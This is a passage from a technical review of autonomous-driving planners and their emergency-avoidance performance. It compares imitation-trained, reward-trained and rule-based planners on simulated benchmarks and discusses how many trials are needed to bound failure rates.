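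Recoveries reduced collisions by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which supports the distinction between recovery and evasion. The last row shows that imitation can teach avoidance when the data contain examples of it. To create those scenes, software searched for movements of another car that would make each planner crash, then calculated an escape for the planner to copy. The search found mostly cut-ins for DiffusionDrive and a wider mix for SparseDrive. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points when trained on its own scenes but only 6.7 when trained on SparseDrive's. A fixed set of test emergencies could therefore miss the situations in which a particular policy is weakest.

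Theocharous and colleagues' result for SparseDrive is probably somewhat optimistic. They kept the version from the second round of training because it performed best in closed loop, and if they measured this on NeuroNCAP, they used the test itself to choose the version. The model's path error in ordinary recorded driving also rose, from 0.95 to 1.62 meters at 3 seconds.

### Cloned policies and the alternatives

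Bench2Drive, the set of 220 short CARLA routes, reports emergency braking separately. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds networks that score possible speeds by their consequences, such as collisions, instead of by their resemblance to an expert's. This raised UniAD's emergency-braking score by 46.7 points but lowered a stronger planner's from 91.66 to 75.00. The paper attributes the difference to the experts the planners learned from. Collision scoring had room to improve planners that learned from a reinforcement learning expert, but very little room to improve one that learned from a rule-based expert.

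A policy that copies a good program can pass most emergency-braking tests when the demonstrations include plenty of staged emergencies, but it may still fail in new emergencies. Sahu and colleagues tested two policies with high Bench2Drive scores on 100 new CARLA routes, 75 with work zones, 10 with jaywalking pedestrians and 15 with pedestrians or others hidden from view. LEAD, the policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained on their revised expert, scored 94.70 on Bench2Drive but 39.95 on the new routes. SimLingo, which uses only cameras and a language model, dropped from 85.07 to 41.00. LEAD collided on 7 of the 10 jaywalking routes and SimLingo on 5.

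In one scene, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. She was visible to LEAD for 1.2 seconds before the collision, but LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating and hit her at 13 miles per hour. She was visible to SimLingo for only 0.65 seconds, and it hit her at 22 miles per hour. Even if SimLingo had braked at 0.7 g from the first image that showed her, it would have hit her at about 7 miles per hour, so it would have needed to approach more slowly to avoid her.

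Policies trained with rewards generally do better than plain clones, though few results isolate evasive maneuvers. BC-SAC failed about 55% less often than cloning on Waymo's hardest scenes. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier imitation-trained policies failed every route of a long CARLA benchmark, and that reinforcement learning improved its own policies on every measure. But long routes require many skills, so a failed route doesn't show that the policy missed an evasive maneuver. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that policies without a learned estimate of an action's consequences usually crashed or left the road in its dangerous scenes.

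Hand-written rules also remain competitive. Ghosh and colleagues tested planners in 2,201 work-zone scenes reconstructed from dashcam videos. The planners received exact positions instead of images and had been trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving.

| Planner | Type | Score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8 |
| PLUTO without its rules | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5 |
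| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2 |
| PLUTO | Learned, with rules | 57.5 | 4.7 |

PlanTF made little progress along its routes, so its low collision rate doesn't show that it avoids hazards well. All the planners did poorly at the lane changes that the work zones required.

### How many trials are enough?

M4 hit the parked car in 2 of 20 trials, so the best single estimate of its true failure rate is 10%. With only 20 trials, though, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If the true rate were 31.7%, M4 would still hit the car two or fewer times in 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 1.2%, M4 would hit the car two or more times in about 2.5% of them.

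A test this small can still separate two policies that differ a lot. If M0 failed in 10 of 20 trials and M4 in 2, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.4% of the time. The LEAD and SimLingo results on jaywalking routes don't separate the policies. Seven collisions in 10 is consistent with a true collision rate between 35% and 93%, and five in 10 with a rate between 19% and 81%.

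A policy that passes every trial in a test may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10% and n = 30, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

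These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but simulated trials often aren't. The 20 parked-car trials combined four locations with five speeds, so a weakness at one location could affect five trials. Theocharous and colleagues ran each model 2,000 times on NeuroNCAP, using 100 random variations of each of 20 scenarios. If all 2,000 trials were independent, the margin of error on a 28.2% collision rate would be about 2 percentage points either way. If the variations of each scenario nearly always had the same outcome, it would be closer to 20 points. The true margin is somewhere in between. Adding variations reduces it only up to a point, and reducing it further requires more scenarios.

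### What a simulated pass doesn't show

Passing a staged test shows only that a policy can handle the hazards in that test. Seyam and colleagues' artificial scenes always had a single threatening vehicle and never a pedestrian or cyclist. When they labeled one set of scenes with "always brake as hard as possible" instead of a calculated escape, DiffusionDrive's NeuroNCAP collision rate was 33.1%, compared with 30.8%. They explain that stopping is usually enough to avoid a single vehicle when there is no cross traffic. A policy that can't swerve could therefore pass many of these tests.

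The simulated car may also swerve in ways a real one can't, and Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that their avoidance paths don't account for the full physics of the vehicle. Artificial images can also make hazards easier or harder to detect. In the same study's 20 test scenes, SparseDrive detected the inserted vehicle in 99.5% of observations at 5 to 15 meters, but only 71.8% at 25 to 35 meters. At 40 miles per hour, a car braking at 0.7 g needs about 23 meters to stop, so a car that passed the test could crash on a real road if it detected the hazard 10 meters later.

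Open-loop tests also don't account for the time a policy needs to compute its path. Huang and colleagues compared a policy that plans in 0.2 seconds with a version that first writes out its reasoning and takes 1.7 seconds. The two scored nearly the same, 70.91 and 70.23. At 25 miles per hour, a car using the slower version would travel 19 meters before the plan was ready.

To estimate a crash rate per mile from the failure rate in staged emergencies, developers also need to know how often each hazard occurs on the roads where the car will drive, and how often the policy's own driving creates it. They can't easily measure this on the road because emergencies are rare there. If a safety driver takes over during one, the recording doesn't show whether the policy would have made the maneuver.
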